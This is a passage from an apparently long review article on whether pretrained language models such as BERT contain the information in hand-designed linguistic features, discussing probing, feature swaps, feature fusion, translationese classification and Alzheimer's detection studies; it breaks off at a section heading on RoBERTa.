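# Do pretrained language models already contain the information in hand-designed linguistic features?

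## Hand-designed features and learned representations

A program that sorts texts by reading level, author or original language must first turn each text into numbers. For decades, people chose what those numbers measured. To predict reading difficulty, for example, a researcher would count the words per sentence and the syllables per word, then pass the counts to a simple statistical classifier. A pretrained language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes its own long list of numbers for each text, and nobody decides in advance what any of them stands for. Classifiers built on these learned numbers are usually more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether the learned numbers include everything the old counts measured.

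### Features that people design

Lee and Lee (2023), in *LFTK*, which presents an open-source library of such features, define a hand-designed (or "handcrafted") feature as a single number that a uniquely identifiable method produces from a text. The method can be almost anything, but the output is always one integer or decimal. Take an invented sentence:

*The old dog chased the cat that stole the fish.*

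| Feature | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Count the words | 10 |
| Characters per word | Divide the 37 letters by the 10 words | 3.7 |
| Type-token ratio | Divide the 8 different words by the 10 words | 0.8 |
| Noun count | Count *dog*, *cat* and *fish* | 3 |
| Parse-tree depth | Count the links on the longest path down from the main verb | 4 |

The last row is based on a dependency parse, which links every word except the main verb to the word it depends on. The longest chain here has four links, from *chased* to *cat* to *stole* to *fish* to the final *the*.

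A classifier that uses these features receives only the list (10, 3.7, 0.8, 3, 4). Swapping the dog and the cat changes the event the sentence describes but leaves all five numbers the same. This loss of information hardly matters for estimating reading difficulty, but it is severe for most other purposes.

The rules also involve small decisions. The ratio of 0.8 treats *The* and *the* as one word, while a case-sensitive count gives 0.9. Lee and Lee found that published studies differ even in how they implement average words per sentence, which is part of the reason they built a shared library. People choose what hand-designed features measure, but computing them can rely on machine learning. Counting nouns requires a part-of-speech tagger and measuring tree depth requires a parser, and both are now usually trained neural networks. LFTK uses the software package spaCy for this work, and one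 of the four spaCy configurations that Lee and Lee timed is built on a transformer, the same kind of network as BERT.

LFTK holds 220 features, of which 65 are basic counts and 155 are simple arithmetic on those counts. Lee and Lee sort them into four branches:

- Surface features (24) involve no particular linguistic property: totals and averages of characters, syllables, words and sentences.
- Lexical features (70) describe the vocabulary, for instance how varied it is or how difficult the words are.
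- Syntactic features (69) are, in this library, almost all counts and averages of parts of speech.
- Discourse features (57) are meant to reflect how a text hangs together, though in practice LFTK counts named entities such as people, places and organisations.

Some lexical features draw on resources outside the text. One uses a list, compiled by Victor Kuperman and colleagues, of the ages at which people learn more than 30,000 English words. Another uses word frequencies from American film and television subtitles. These features are an interesting test of whether a model already holds the same information, because they cannot be computed from the text alone.

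Older readability formulas also count as features. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level is 0.39 times the words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the syllables per word, minus 15.59. The example sentence has ten one-syllable words, so it scores 0.11, which is below first grade in American schools.

LFTK has no family of features for the shape of the parse tree. Researchers measure that with tools such as Profiling-UD, whose 124 features include tree depth, clause length, the share of subordinate clauses and how often the subject comes before the verb. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) used Profiling-UD to describe the wording of prompts.

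These totals overstate how much distinct information the features contain, because many of the features are correlated. Wong and Tanner (2026), in *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment*, grouped LFTK features whose rank correlation exceeded 0.7 and kept one from each group. This reduced the English set from 211 features to 59. The features' usefulness also varies greatly by task. In Lee and Lee's data, the number of different words in a student essay has a correlation of 0.83 with its grade, while no feature's correlation with the truthfulness of political statements reaches 0.1.

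### Vectors that a model learns

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The original BERT has about 100 million parameters, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Pretraining is the long initial phase in which the model is trained to predict words in a very large body of ordinary text. BERT is trained on a variant of this task. Training picks out 15% of the tokens, hides most of these, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at restoring the originals from the words on both sides. Pretraining doesn't use labels for features such as nouns or sentence length, so any such information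 in the model's internal numbers is there either because it helped with prediction or by accident.

Those internal numbers come in vectors, which are ordered lists of fixed length. BERT's smaller version, BERT-base, uses 768 numbers per vector. It starts by looking up one vector for each token and adding another that encodes the token's position. The results then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, 96 or more in some large models. In each layer a step called attention mixes information between tokens. Stripped to its core, the mixture for token *i* is

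a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j

where x_j is the current vector of token *j*. The weights α_ij add up to one, and they are larger for tokens whose vectors are more similar to that of token *i*. The layer adds this mixture to the token's existing vector, then puts each vector separately through a small network and adds that output as well.

The three occurrences of *the* in the example sentence start with the same vector, apart from position. A few layers later their vectors differ because each has taken in information from different surrounding words. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. To represent a whole text with one vector, researchers either average the token vectors or, as Jurafsky and Martin describe for BERT, use the final vector of a special marker placed at the start of every input.

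To use the model for a task such as grading difficulty, a researcher adds a small classifier on top and trains it on labelled examples. If this training also changes the weights of the pretrained model, it is called fine-tuning. If the researcher holds those weights fixed, the model is frozen and training changes only the classifier. In *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, the best frozen set-up for finding names in text came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning on F1, a score that combines missed names with false alarms. But the choice between freezing and fine-tuning matters a good deal when studying what a model contains, because a feature found in a fine-tuned model may come from pretraining or from the labels of the new task.

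### Probes, swaps and fusion

A probe is a small classifier or regression that tries to predict a property of a text from a model's representation of it at a given layer. To probe for noun count, a researcher computes the count by rule for several thousand sentences, runs the same sentences through the model, fits a linear regression from the 768 numbers in each representation to the count, and checks its predictions on new sentences. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) applied linear probes to ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, and recovered word length, type-token ratio and punctuation density, among other features, about equally well before and after fine-tuning. A good score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because, as Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), probes extract a surprising amount even from networks with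 random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One remedy, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that score from the real one. Even a well-controlled success shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it.

A feature swap tests why one system beats another. Suppose BERT outperforms a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, when the SVM uses hand-designed features. The two systems differ in both features and classifier, so the comparison does not show which is responsible. In a swap, the SVM receives BERT's vectors, and BERT or its top layer receives the designed features. If the SVM now matches BERT, the advantage came from the features. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining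 Translationese*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, on telling translated text from original text. A swap shows which set of features works better, but not whether one set contains the information in the other. BERT's vectors could perform much better and still lack something that one of the designed features measures.

Feature fusion tests whether hand-designed features add information missing from a learned representation by giving a classifier both. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It fine-tunes a language model to predict human quality ratings, freezes it, appends a selection of linguistic features to the model's vector for each text, and trains an SVM on the combined list. With BERT-base and the five features of the example sentence, that list would have 773 entries. The baseline is the same SVM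 trained on the 768 learned numbers alone. If the longer list gives better predictions on new texts, the designed features supplied something that this classifier could not get from the vector. A tie is harder to interpret, because the features may have been redundant or there may have been too few training examples for the SVM to pick out five useful numbers among 773.

### Why the question arose

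Researchers first compared hand-designed features with learned representations by accuracy. *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (2021) found that SVMs with hand-designed features trailed BERT by about 20 percentage points at recognising translations. Wong and Tanner report a similar pattern in classifying Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian sentences by reading difficulty, using the six-level European scale for language learners. The best feature-based classifier for each language chose the right level for 44% to 51% of sentences, and the best fine-tuned transformer did so for 53% to 64%.

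Yet feature-based systems stayed in use because people know what their inputs mean. A teacher can check a claim that a text is hard because it has long sentences and words that children learn late, whereas the 768 numbers in a BERT vector aren't labeled with what they measure. Wong and Tanner add that difficulty ratings are subjective and come from small groups of raters, so a model can score well by matching surface patterns in the ratings, and accuracy alone is a weak reason to trust it. Designed features also take little computation. Motger and colleagues used them to predict how well a prompt would work before running any large model on it, and accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in performance.

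Many researchers therefore combined hand-designed features with learned representations in hybrid models, a method called feature fusion. The results raised the current question of whether pretrained models already contain the information in those features. The features seem to carry information that a transformer's representation lacks if adding them improves the model. If they make no difference, the representation may already contain that information.

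Researchers have drawn three conclusions. Some hold that pretrained models already contain the hand-designed features. Others hold that these features still add information, since some models that combine them with a pretrained model outperform the pretrained model alone. A third group replies that the answer depends on what "contain" means, because a vector can determine a feature in principle even when no function available to the classifier can compute it. The theory of usable information is meant to measure this gap.

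Much of the direct evidence on all sides comes from BERT and models of its generation, which are very small by current standards. This is true even of recent work. The encoders that Wong and Tanner tested in 2026 were BERT and close relatives of it, and the only text model in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of how far linguistic features can account for a model's representations, is BERT-base. Researchers have probed newer models for some properties. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) covers models from BERT to the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but it looks for the identity and grammatical form of single words. Finding a verb's tense with a probe is little evidence about whether the same model represents type-token ratio or tree depth.

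## The view that models already contain the hand-designed features

A hand-designed feature is calculated from a text, and a language model receives the same text. Many of the properties these features measure, such as parts of speech, clause structure and the rarity of words, also help to predict a hidden word, so learning to compute them improves a model's performance in pretraining. On this view, the hand-designed features are a small, readable part of what the model has already learned, and adding them is a waste of effort.

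That explanation is plausible, but reasoning about training cannot establish what a trained network contains. Two experiments offer the strongest support for the view. One, from 2022, moved features between BERT and an SVM, and the other, from 2019, supplied grammatical labels to a model from the generation just before BERT.

### Swapping features between BERT and an SVM

Translationese is the set of systematic differences between translated text and text originally written in the same language. Translators may carry over grammar from the source, for example, or choose plainer words than a native author would. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues worked with 42,000 German paragraphs from the proceedings of the European Parliament, half originally in German and half translated from Spanish. The paragraphs average 80 tokens. A classifier has to decide whether each one is original or translated,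 and guessing would be right half the time.

The 108 designed features came from the group's earlier study, *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*:

- Surface features (3): average word length, syllable ratio and paragraph length.
- Lexical features (2): type-token ratio and lexical density, which is the share of content words.
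- Part-of-speech features (18): the share of each tag.
- Language-model scores (60): how probable the paragraph is under simple statistical models that predict each word, or each part of speech, from at most four neighbours on one side.
- Frequency bands (25): how many of the paragraph's word sequences are common, rare or absent in a reference corpus.

Of the 108 features, 85 depend on a reference corpus of about 30,000 further paragraphs of original German. More than half of the "hand-designed" features are outputs from small language models, and none measure tree depth or clause structure.

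The first set of results covers the two standard systems and the swaps between them.

| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 108 designed features | Linear SVM | 73.2% |
| 108 designed features | BERT's output layer alone | 72.0% |
| 108 designed features | Gradient boosting | 72.3% |
| Text | Pretrained BERT, fine-tuned | 92.2% |
| Text | BERT trained from scratch | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned BERT's vector (768 numbers) | Linear SVM | 92.0% |
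| The same vector, compressed to 108 numbers | Linear SVM | 92.0% |
| Designed features, spread over 1 position | BERT trained from scratch | 57% |
| Designed features, spread over 80 positions | BERT trained from scratch | 72.8% |
| Designed features, spread over 256 positions | BERT trained from scratch | 72.7% |
| Designed features, spread over 80 positions | Pretrained BERT, fine-tuned | 68.0% |

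For the last four rows, the researchers had to adapt the designed features, which form a single list, to BERT, which expects a sequence of vectors, one per token. They added two small linear layers that turn the list into a sequence of 1, 80 or 256 vectors, which they used in place of the token vectors. The one-vector version was unstable, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

The choice of classifier made little difference to scores on the designed features. An SVM, a single linear layer, a gradient-boosting classifier (which combines many small decision trees) and two versions of the full BERT architecture all scored between 72.0% and 73.2%. This is the most convincing result in the study, because if BERT's lead came from its attention layers, the BERT architectures should have outscored the SVM on the same 108 features, but they scored slightly lower.

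The swap in the other direction, which puts a linear SVM on fine-tuned BERT's 768-number vector, doesn't measure what pretraining alone provides. Fine-tuning had already reshaped the vector for this task, and the study reports no result for an SVM on BERT without fine-tuning. BERT's own output layer is also a linear function of that vector, so a linear SVM can always draw the same boundary, and a score far below 92% would have been strange. The SVM's 92.0% therefore shows that fine-tuned BERT does the processing for this task before its last layer.

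The ceiling is also specific to this list of features. In the earlier study, the 108 features reached 76.2% on the German–Spanish pair, and BERT reached 94.4%. An SVM using a different set of hand-designed features, the frequencies of the thousand most common sequences of three part-of-speech tags, reached 80.3%. Using those features instead would have narrowed the gap with BERT by about four points, but most of it would have remained.

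### Training BERT on the designed features first

None of these swaps directly tests whether BERT contains the designed features, but a further set of experiments comes closer. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues trained a network with BERT's architecture and random initial weights to read a paragraph and output all 108 feature values. They then replaced the output layer with one that labels the paragraph as translated or original. In some versions they froze the feature-trained layers, and in others they let training on the new task change them.

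| Feature-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 12 layers frozen, new linear output layer | 59.6% |
| All 12 layers frozen, SVM on the vector | 74.9% |
| All 12 layers frozen, SVM on the vector compressed to 108 numbers | 70.3% |
| All 12 layers fine-tuned | 89.3% |
| 6 feature-trained layers frozen, 6 new layers on top | 67.5% |
| 6 feature-trained layers and 6 new layers, all fine-tuned | 89.0% |

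The network learned to predict the features with a mean squared error of 0.0041. If the researchers scaled the features as in their earlier study, so that each has a maximum size of 1, a typical error is about 0.06. Whether that is good depends on how much each feature varies. If nearly all of a feature's values lie within 0.06 of their average, a network could do as well by always predicting the average. A single error figure for all 108 features therefore doesn't show which of them the network learned to predict better than that.

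A low score from one simple classifier is poor evidence that information is missing. The new output layer scored 59.6% on the frozen vector, but an SVM on the same vector scored 74.9%, slightly more than an SVM on the designed features themselves. Both classifiers are linear, so the 15-point gap must come mostly from how training fitted them. The output layer isn't a weak classifier in general, since it reached 72.0% when given the designed features directly.

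The row on compression has a discrepancy. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, to shrink the 768 numbers to 108. They write that accuracy was "around 75% for both settings", with and without compression, but their table gives 74.9% without it and 70.3% with it. The final version, published by the BlackboxNLP workshop, has the same mismatch. The 4.6-point gap is too large to come from rounding, so either the sentence or the table is wrong.

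The 74.9% alone is enough to support their conclusion from these rows that the network had encoded the designed features well enough. If the table is right, though, classification is slightly better with the uncompressed vector than with the original features, and worse with the compressed one. The same compression did not make classification worse with fine-tuned BERT's vector. This difference would make sense, because fine-tuning for a label tends to make that label one of the main directions of variation, while training on 108 other targets does not.

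### From equal accuracy to a subset

The argument that BERT contains the designed features rests on a comparison of two networks. BERT trained from scratch on the labelled paragraphs reached 89.3%, and so did a network that first learned the 108 features and then went through the same training. If the features held useful information that the first network could not learn on its own, the second should have scored higher. It did not, even though the features drew on 30,000 paragraphs of German that the first network never saw. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues conclude that the designed features are probably "a (possibly partial) subset" of what BERT learns.

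The two networks would also tie if fine-tuning had erased the features. The researchers say that the features may be a subset of what the from-scratch network learns, or that training may have discarded them. Later they write that fine-tuning "dissolves" the earlier knowledge. If that is right, the networks are equally accurate because they end up much the same, and neither needs to encode type-token ratio or similar features. Training the SVM or a probe to recover the 108 values from the fine-tuned network would have distinguished between the two explanations.

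Accuracy in predicting the label is also a limited test of whether a network contains the features, because many of them may not help predict it. The earlier study tested each of the 108 features on a mixed German, English and Spanish version of the task, and found that only 55 had a statistically significant linear relationship with the true label. Type-token ratio was one of those that did not. Unless the remaining features matter in combination, a network trained only to recognise translations could be just as accurate without computing them. Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network contains the information in these features, which make up roughly half of the set.

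The earlier study also reports correlations that give this view little support. Of the 108 features, 56 significantly predicted BERT's output probabilities, and these were almost exactly the features that predicted the true labels. This overlap is expected, because a classifier that is right about 90% of the time produces outputs close to the labels, so anything that correlates with the labels will correlate with its outputs. Each feature also explained very little of the variation. The researchers were right not to conclude that the designed features explain the learned ones.

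An improvement of a few tenths of a point from the designed features would also be hard to detect, because the test set has only 6,344 paragraphs and accuracy varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between training runs.

The larger difficulty is that the matching scores come from two networks that were not pretrained. Both started from random weights and were trained on about 2.4 million tokens of parliamentary speech, using the label on each paragraph (and, for one of them, the feature values) but no word prediction. Applying the argument to pretrained BERT means assuming that BERT, which was trained on far more text and scores 2.9 points higher, contains at least as much information as they do. That is a reasonable guess, but the extra accuracy could come from a different kind of knowledge, and the attribution results give some reason to think that part of it does.

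### What integrated gradients can and cannot show

To look inside the networks, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method for dividing up a network's output among its inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input number *i* as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is a baseline that represents the absence of information. The formula averages the slope of the output with respect to x_i along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies that average by the change in x_i.

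A function that equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1 shows why the method uses the whole path. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope at the input is zero, so a method that used only that slope would attribute none of the change to x. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by adding up the slopes at 20 to 300 points.

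Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used the vector of the padding token, a filler with no meaning, as the baseline. They computed an attribution for each of the 768 numbers in each token's initial vector, then averaged these attributions into one score per token. A positive score means the token pushed the network towards the correct label.

They found that the from-scratch network and the two fine-tuned, feature-trained networks gave similar scores to the same tokens. The frozen networks gave very different scores, and many tokens that counted against the correct label in the fully frozen network counted in favour of it in the from-scratch network. Fine-tuned pretrained BERT resembled the from-scratch network overall, but some scores had the opposite sign and the peaks fell on different tokens. During training, some scores in the from-scratch network reversed sign, while the feature-trained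 network settled into its pattern early. The researchers take this as a sign that the designed features were a useful starting point, and therefore as support for the subset view.

This evidence is weaker than the accuracy results. The comparison between networks relies on visual inspection of one translated and one original paragraph, without a numerical measure of similarity. It also partly counts against the view, because only the frozen networks are certain to be using the designed features, and their attributions look least like those of the from-scratch network. The researchers grant that the two kinds of information are not identical and suggest that they partly overlap. Any training on the same German paragraphs might have produced the early settling. A network first trained to predict shuffled or irrelevant values would have been a useful control.

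A more basic problem is that integrated gradients assigns credit to tokens, while a designed feature is usually a property of the whole paragraph. The maps for two networks could both give *sagte* ("said") a high score even if one network responded to the past tense and the other to the word's frequency or its effect on average word length. Sundararajan and colleagues state that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses, and many designed features consist entirely of interactions. A word's effect on type-token ratio, for instance, depends on which other words appear in the paragraph.

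How to divide credit between inputs that act together is partly a matter of convention. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a rival method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call this choice "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients is uniquely justified among methods of its type. Later researchers found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of conditions under which the method is unique.

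The method is better suited to finding individual words that a classifier relies on. Averaged over the test set, the tokens that pushed pretrained BERT most strongly towards "translated" included *nicaragua*, *bilbao* and *colombia*, while *stuttgart* pushed it towards "original". For the feature-trained network after fine-tuning, the strongest tokens for "translated" included *spanien*, *barcelona* and *spanischen*. Speeches given in Spanish mention Spanish-speaking places more often, so these words predict the label but don't reflect how translators write. A bullet point counted as a sign of original German and a semicolon as a sign of translation. These may also be accidents of the dataset, although Spanish writers may use more semicolons and translators may keep them.

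Other tokens look like real translationese. Simple past forms such as *sagte* and *erklärte* ("explained") ranked high among the signs of translation. German speakers tend to use the perfect tense in conversation (*hat gesagt*) and the simple past in writing, so translators working on the text of a speech may have used the written form more often.

The place names weaken the subset argument. A network that can recognise Bilbao has less need of part-of-speech ratios, so a head start in those ratios may have made no difference because the network had other cues, rather than because it already had the ratios. Pretraining seems to have helped BERT use a wider range of place names. Only pretrained BERT made much use of places outside Europe, which the researchers attribute to its pretraining on Wikipedia. However, *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues,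 2023) later found that hiding names lowered BERT's score by only about three points, so BERT must also rely heavily on other cues.

The study neither probed pretrained BERT for each of the 108 features before any fine-tuning nor fused those features with BERT's vector. Either of these simple tests would have addressed the subset claim directly. The results show that these designed features carry much less information about the label than BERT's do, and that learning them first did not help.

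### Adding shallow syntax to ELMo

Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, had already run a fusion test with a different kind of designed information. Shallow syntax divides a sentence into short, non-overlapping phrases, called chunks, and labels each one. *The old dog chased the cat* becomes a noun phrase (*the old dog*), a verb phrase (*chased*) and another noun phrase (*the cat*). Chunk labels aren't quite hand-designed features in the sense used so far, because each one assigns a category to a phrase rather than a single number to a text. But people chose the eleven labels and the rules behind them. A trained tagger assigns the labels with an F1 of 97%.

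The pretrained model was a transformer version of ELMo, which came out shortly before BERT and learned to predict words from left to right and from right to left. The researchers added chunks in two ways:

- In the first, they gave chunk labels directly to the task model, as a short learned vector for each token alongside ELMo's vector.
- In the second, they built the chunks into pretraining. A modified ELMo predicted each word from the preceding words plus the position and label of the last completed chunk, with a separate two-layer network to process the chunks.

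They held the pretrained vectors fixed and kept the rest of each task model the same. They also ran the task models without any pretrained vectors, which is the most useful comparison. Sentiment is scored by accuracy and the other tasks by F1.

| Task | No pretrained vectors | With chunk labels | ELMo | ELMo with chunk labels | ELMo pretrained with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names (4 types) | 88.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
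| Finding names (18 types) | 78.5 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Parsing into phrases | 88.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Sentiment (5 classes) | 51.6 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

Chunk labels raised the parsing score by 1.9 points without ELMo but only 0.2 points with it. Gains tend to be smaller near the top of a scale, but the drop is just as clear when measured as a share of the remaining errors: the labels removed about 17% of them without ELMo and about 3% with it. Swayamdipta and colleagues concluded that pretraining of this kind makes additional shallow syntax "largely redundant".

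This is a better test of redundancy than the translationese study, because the pretrained model and the designed information were used together and the researchers knew that the information was useful on its own. Most of the evidence comes from the parsing task, though. Chunk labels had never helped much with finding names, and they slightly hurt sentiment classification even without ELMo, so there was little for pretraining to make redundant on those tasks. The parsing result may also understate the labels' value, because the researchers trained their chunk tagger on many of the same parsed sentences that they used for the parser and did not correct for the overlap. The labels may therefore have been more accurate in the parser's training data than in its test data.

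Pretraining ELMo with chunks brought almost no benefit on the four tasks, even though a linear probe could not recover all the chunk information from ordinary ELMo. The researchers trained linear probes on both models' frozen vectors, and the probe for chunk labels scored 92.2 on ordinary ELMo and 96.9 on the version pretrained with chunks. On nine probes for other properties, the version with chunks did slightly worse on seven. The chunk results make it hard to argue that a model already contains a feature because adding it doesn't help. They support the weaker claim that ELMo had enough of the feature for these tasks.

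The finding also covers only shallow syntax. *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (2020) supplied full dependency trees to pretrained transformers and reported gains in relation extraction and semantic role labelling (identifying who did what to whom). Those gains depended heavily on human-annotated trees. Annotators draw on their understanding of the sentence, which fixed rules can't supply, so the subset view could still hold for features computed by software. *Syntax-BERT* (2021) is harder to reconcile with that view, because it built the relationships in syntax trees into the attention layers of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 and reported consistent improvements over the plain BERT models.

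### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Both central experiments used models from 2018. Three more recent studies of translationese partly update the evidence, but none of them swaps features between classifiers, probes for hand-designed features, or combines hand-designed features with learned ones.

Hand-designed features are still used for measurement. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) trained SVMs on these features, using human writing and human translations in five languages, and then applied the SVMs to text generated by language models. This method is attractive because each feature's weight in the SVM is visible.

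The gap in accuracy persists in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (Kunilovskaya, 2026), which classifies whole English and German speeches from the European Parliament. An SVM with up to 37 grammatical and textual features reached F1 scores of 74% to 84%, while classifiers based on the BERT variants DeBERTa and DistilBERT exceeded 96% accuracy. Kunilovskaya kept the SVM, partly because the neural classifiers might be using cues unrelated to translation. Her comparison somewhat understates what hand-designed features can do, since she reserved three of the best-known ones, including lexical density, for another part of the study.

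*Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) largely controlled for topic. Language models translated each English passage into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically, and classifiers had to tell the two versions apart. Because every passage appears in both classes, classifiers cannot use its subject to distinguish them. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, scored 95.0% on passages from *Oliver Twist*, the novel it had trained on, against 71.0% for an SVM with linguistic features. Since topic could not help, this 24-point lead supports the view that learned features capture more of translationese itself.

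Much of that lead disappeared on modern American texts translated by a different language model, where XLM-RoBERTa fell to 68.9% and the SVM to 63.8%. Some of what XLM-RoBERTa had learned was specific to one book and one translator. The designed features were less accurate to begin with but lost far less. Liu and colleagues' own measure also lost much less accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, scoring 95.8% on *Oliver Twist* and 90.5% on the American texts. It fine-tunes two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from 2024, one on literal and one on idiomatic translations, and compares the probabilities they assign to a new translation given the English source. This measure kept nearly all of its advantage over the designed features, though it used a newer model in a different way and had access to the source text.

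## The view that hand-designed features still add information

Adding chunk labels to ELMo barely changed its scores, but other researchers have improved pretrained models by adding linguistic features. The strongest evidence for the features comes from detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, judging how sentences relate in meaning, and grading essays.

### Detecting Alzheimer's disease

In *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features*, Balagopalan and Novikova (2020) first looked for gaps in BERT, then chose features to fill them. They used DementiaBank, a collection of transcripts in which people with and without Alzheimer's describe the same picture. They split 473 descriptions into about 5,100 utterances, labelled each with its speaker's diagnosis, and fine-tuned BERT to predict the label.

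They then trained probes for five properties on the vector of BERT's special marker at each layer. The scores were lowest for word content (which words a sentence contains) and tree depth. Clinical studies had linked both to Alzheimer's, so Balagopalan and Novikova computed 119 features to match:

- 104 features cover the depth of the parse tree and how often each phrase-structure rule occurs.
- 13 features give the proportion, length and rate of different phrase types.
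- 2 features record whether an utterance contains any of 72 words that suit the picture, such as *cookie* and *stool*, and how many it contains.

| Input | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 features, small neural network | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Text, fine-tuned BERT | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Text and features, fine-tuned BERT | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in specificity, the share of healthy speakers' utterances that the classifier labels correctly. The features hardly improved BERT's sensitivity, which is the same share for patients, even though a screening test is meant to recognise patients.

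The test set has only 409 utterances. If the two BERT scores came from independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 409 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 409) ≈ 0.031

The gap of 0.05 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large roughly one time in ten. But the two models labelled the same utterances, so a paired test is the right one. The model with features got about 20 more utterances right. If there were fewer than about 100 utterances that only one model got right, the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level in a paired test. Balagopalan and Novikova do not report that number, and they give a single score per model with no spread across training runs.

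They also don't say whether they kept all of each speaker's utterances together in either the training data or the test data. They followed the method of Karlekar, Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models*, who also treated each utterance as a separate sample. Keeping whole transcripts together wouldn't have been enough, because the picture descriptions come from 210 people, many of whom repeated the task within a year, according to *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power* (2019). A model trained on a speaker's other utterances can learn that person's habits of speech along with the diagnosis. Such overlap would probably raise all three accuracies, but it is hard to tell whether it would widen or narrow the gap between them. It would also make the calculation above too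 generous, since 409 utterances from a limited number of speakers are weaker evidence than 409 independent ones.

The labels are also noisy in a way that no feature of a single utterance can fix. Karlekar and colleagues point out that patients often produce ordinary utterances, and that their network misclassified lines such as "she's drying dishes".

### What the Alzheimer's probes found

BERT's 22% probe score for word content probably comes from a task in which the probe has to pick which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, so it may not be the serious gap it appears to be. Balagopalan and Novikova took their probing tasks from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which defines the task this way. They describe it as a yes-or-no question about whether a given word occurs in a sentence, but 22% on such a question would be far worse than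 guessing.

| Property | Classes | Score for always guessing the commonest class | Best probe score on fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | 1,000 | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| Tree depth | 8 | 17.9% | 36.1% |
| Top-level phrases | 20 | 5.0% | 80.9% |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 2 | 50.0% | 85.4% |
| Sentence length | 6 | 20.0% | 92.8% |

The word-content probe did about 45 times better than guessing, which is the right baseline. BERT's marker vector clearly holds some information about which words occur, but a simple bag-of-words classifier scores 98% on this task, so that information is much harder to extract from the vector than from the text. The 1,000 words are mid-frequency words from a corpus of books and weren't chosen for their relevance to kitchens, so the score is only weak evidence about whether BERT encodes *cookie*.

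Tree depth is a better candidate for information that BERT lacks, since the probe's score was only twice its baseline. However, the task counts an answer as wrong even if it is off by one level, and when a member of Conneau's team checked a sample of the automatic parses by hand, only 84% were correct. Balagopalan and Novikova also probed BERT only after fine-tuning, so the pretrained model may have encoded depth more clearly, and training on the Alzheimer's labels may have blurred it.

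The study also lacks a control for its central idea that the features helped *because* they filled gaps. The researchers could have added features for properties that BERT encodes well, such as sentence length, and checked whether accuracy stayed at 0.71. Some of the features they did add fall outside the weak group. For example, some phrase-structure rules describe how a sentence divides into its main phrases, which is almost exactly the property on which the probe scored 81%.

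BERT already receives every word of the utterance, so the two features that count words from a list add no new information about the text. The list does add the clinicians' knowledge that *faucet*, *tap* and 70 other words matter for this picture. Without it, BERT would have to learn this from 4,269 training utterances, in which many of the 72 words must be rare.

### Adding semantic dependencies to RoBERTa

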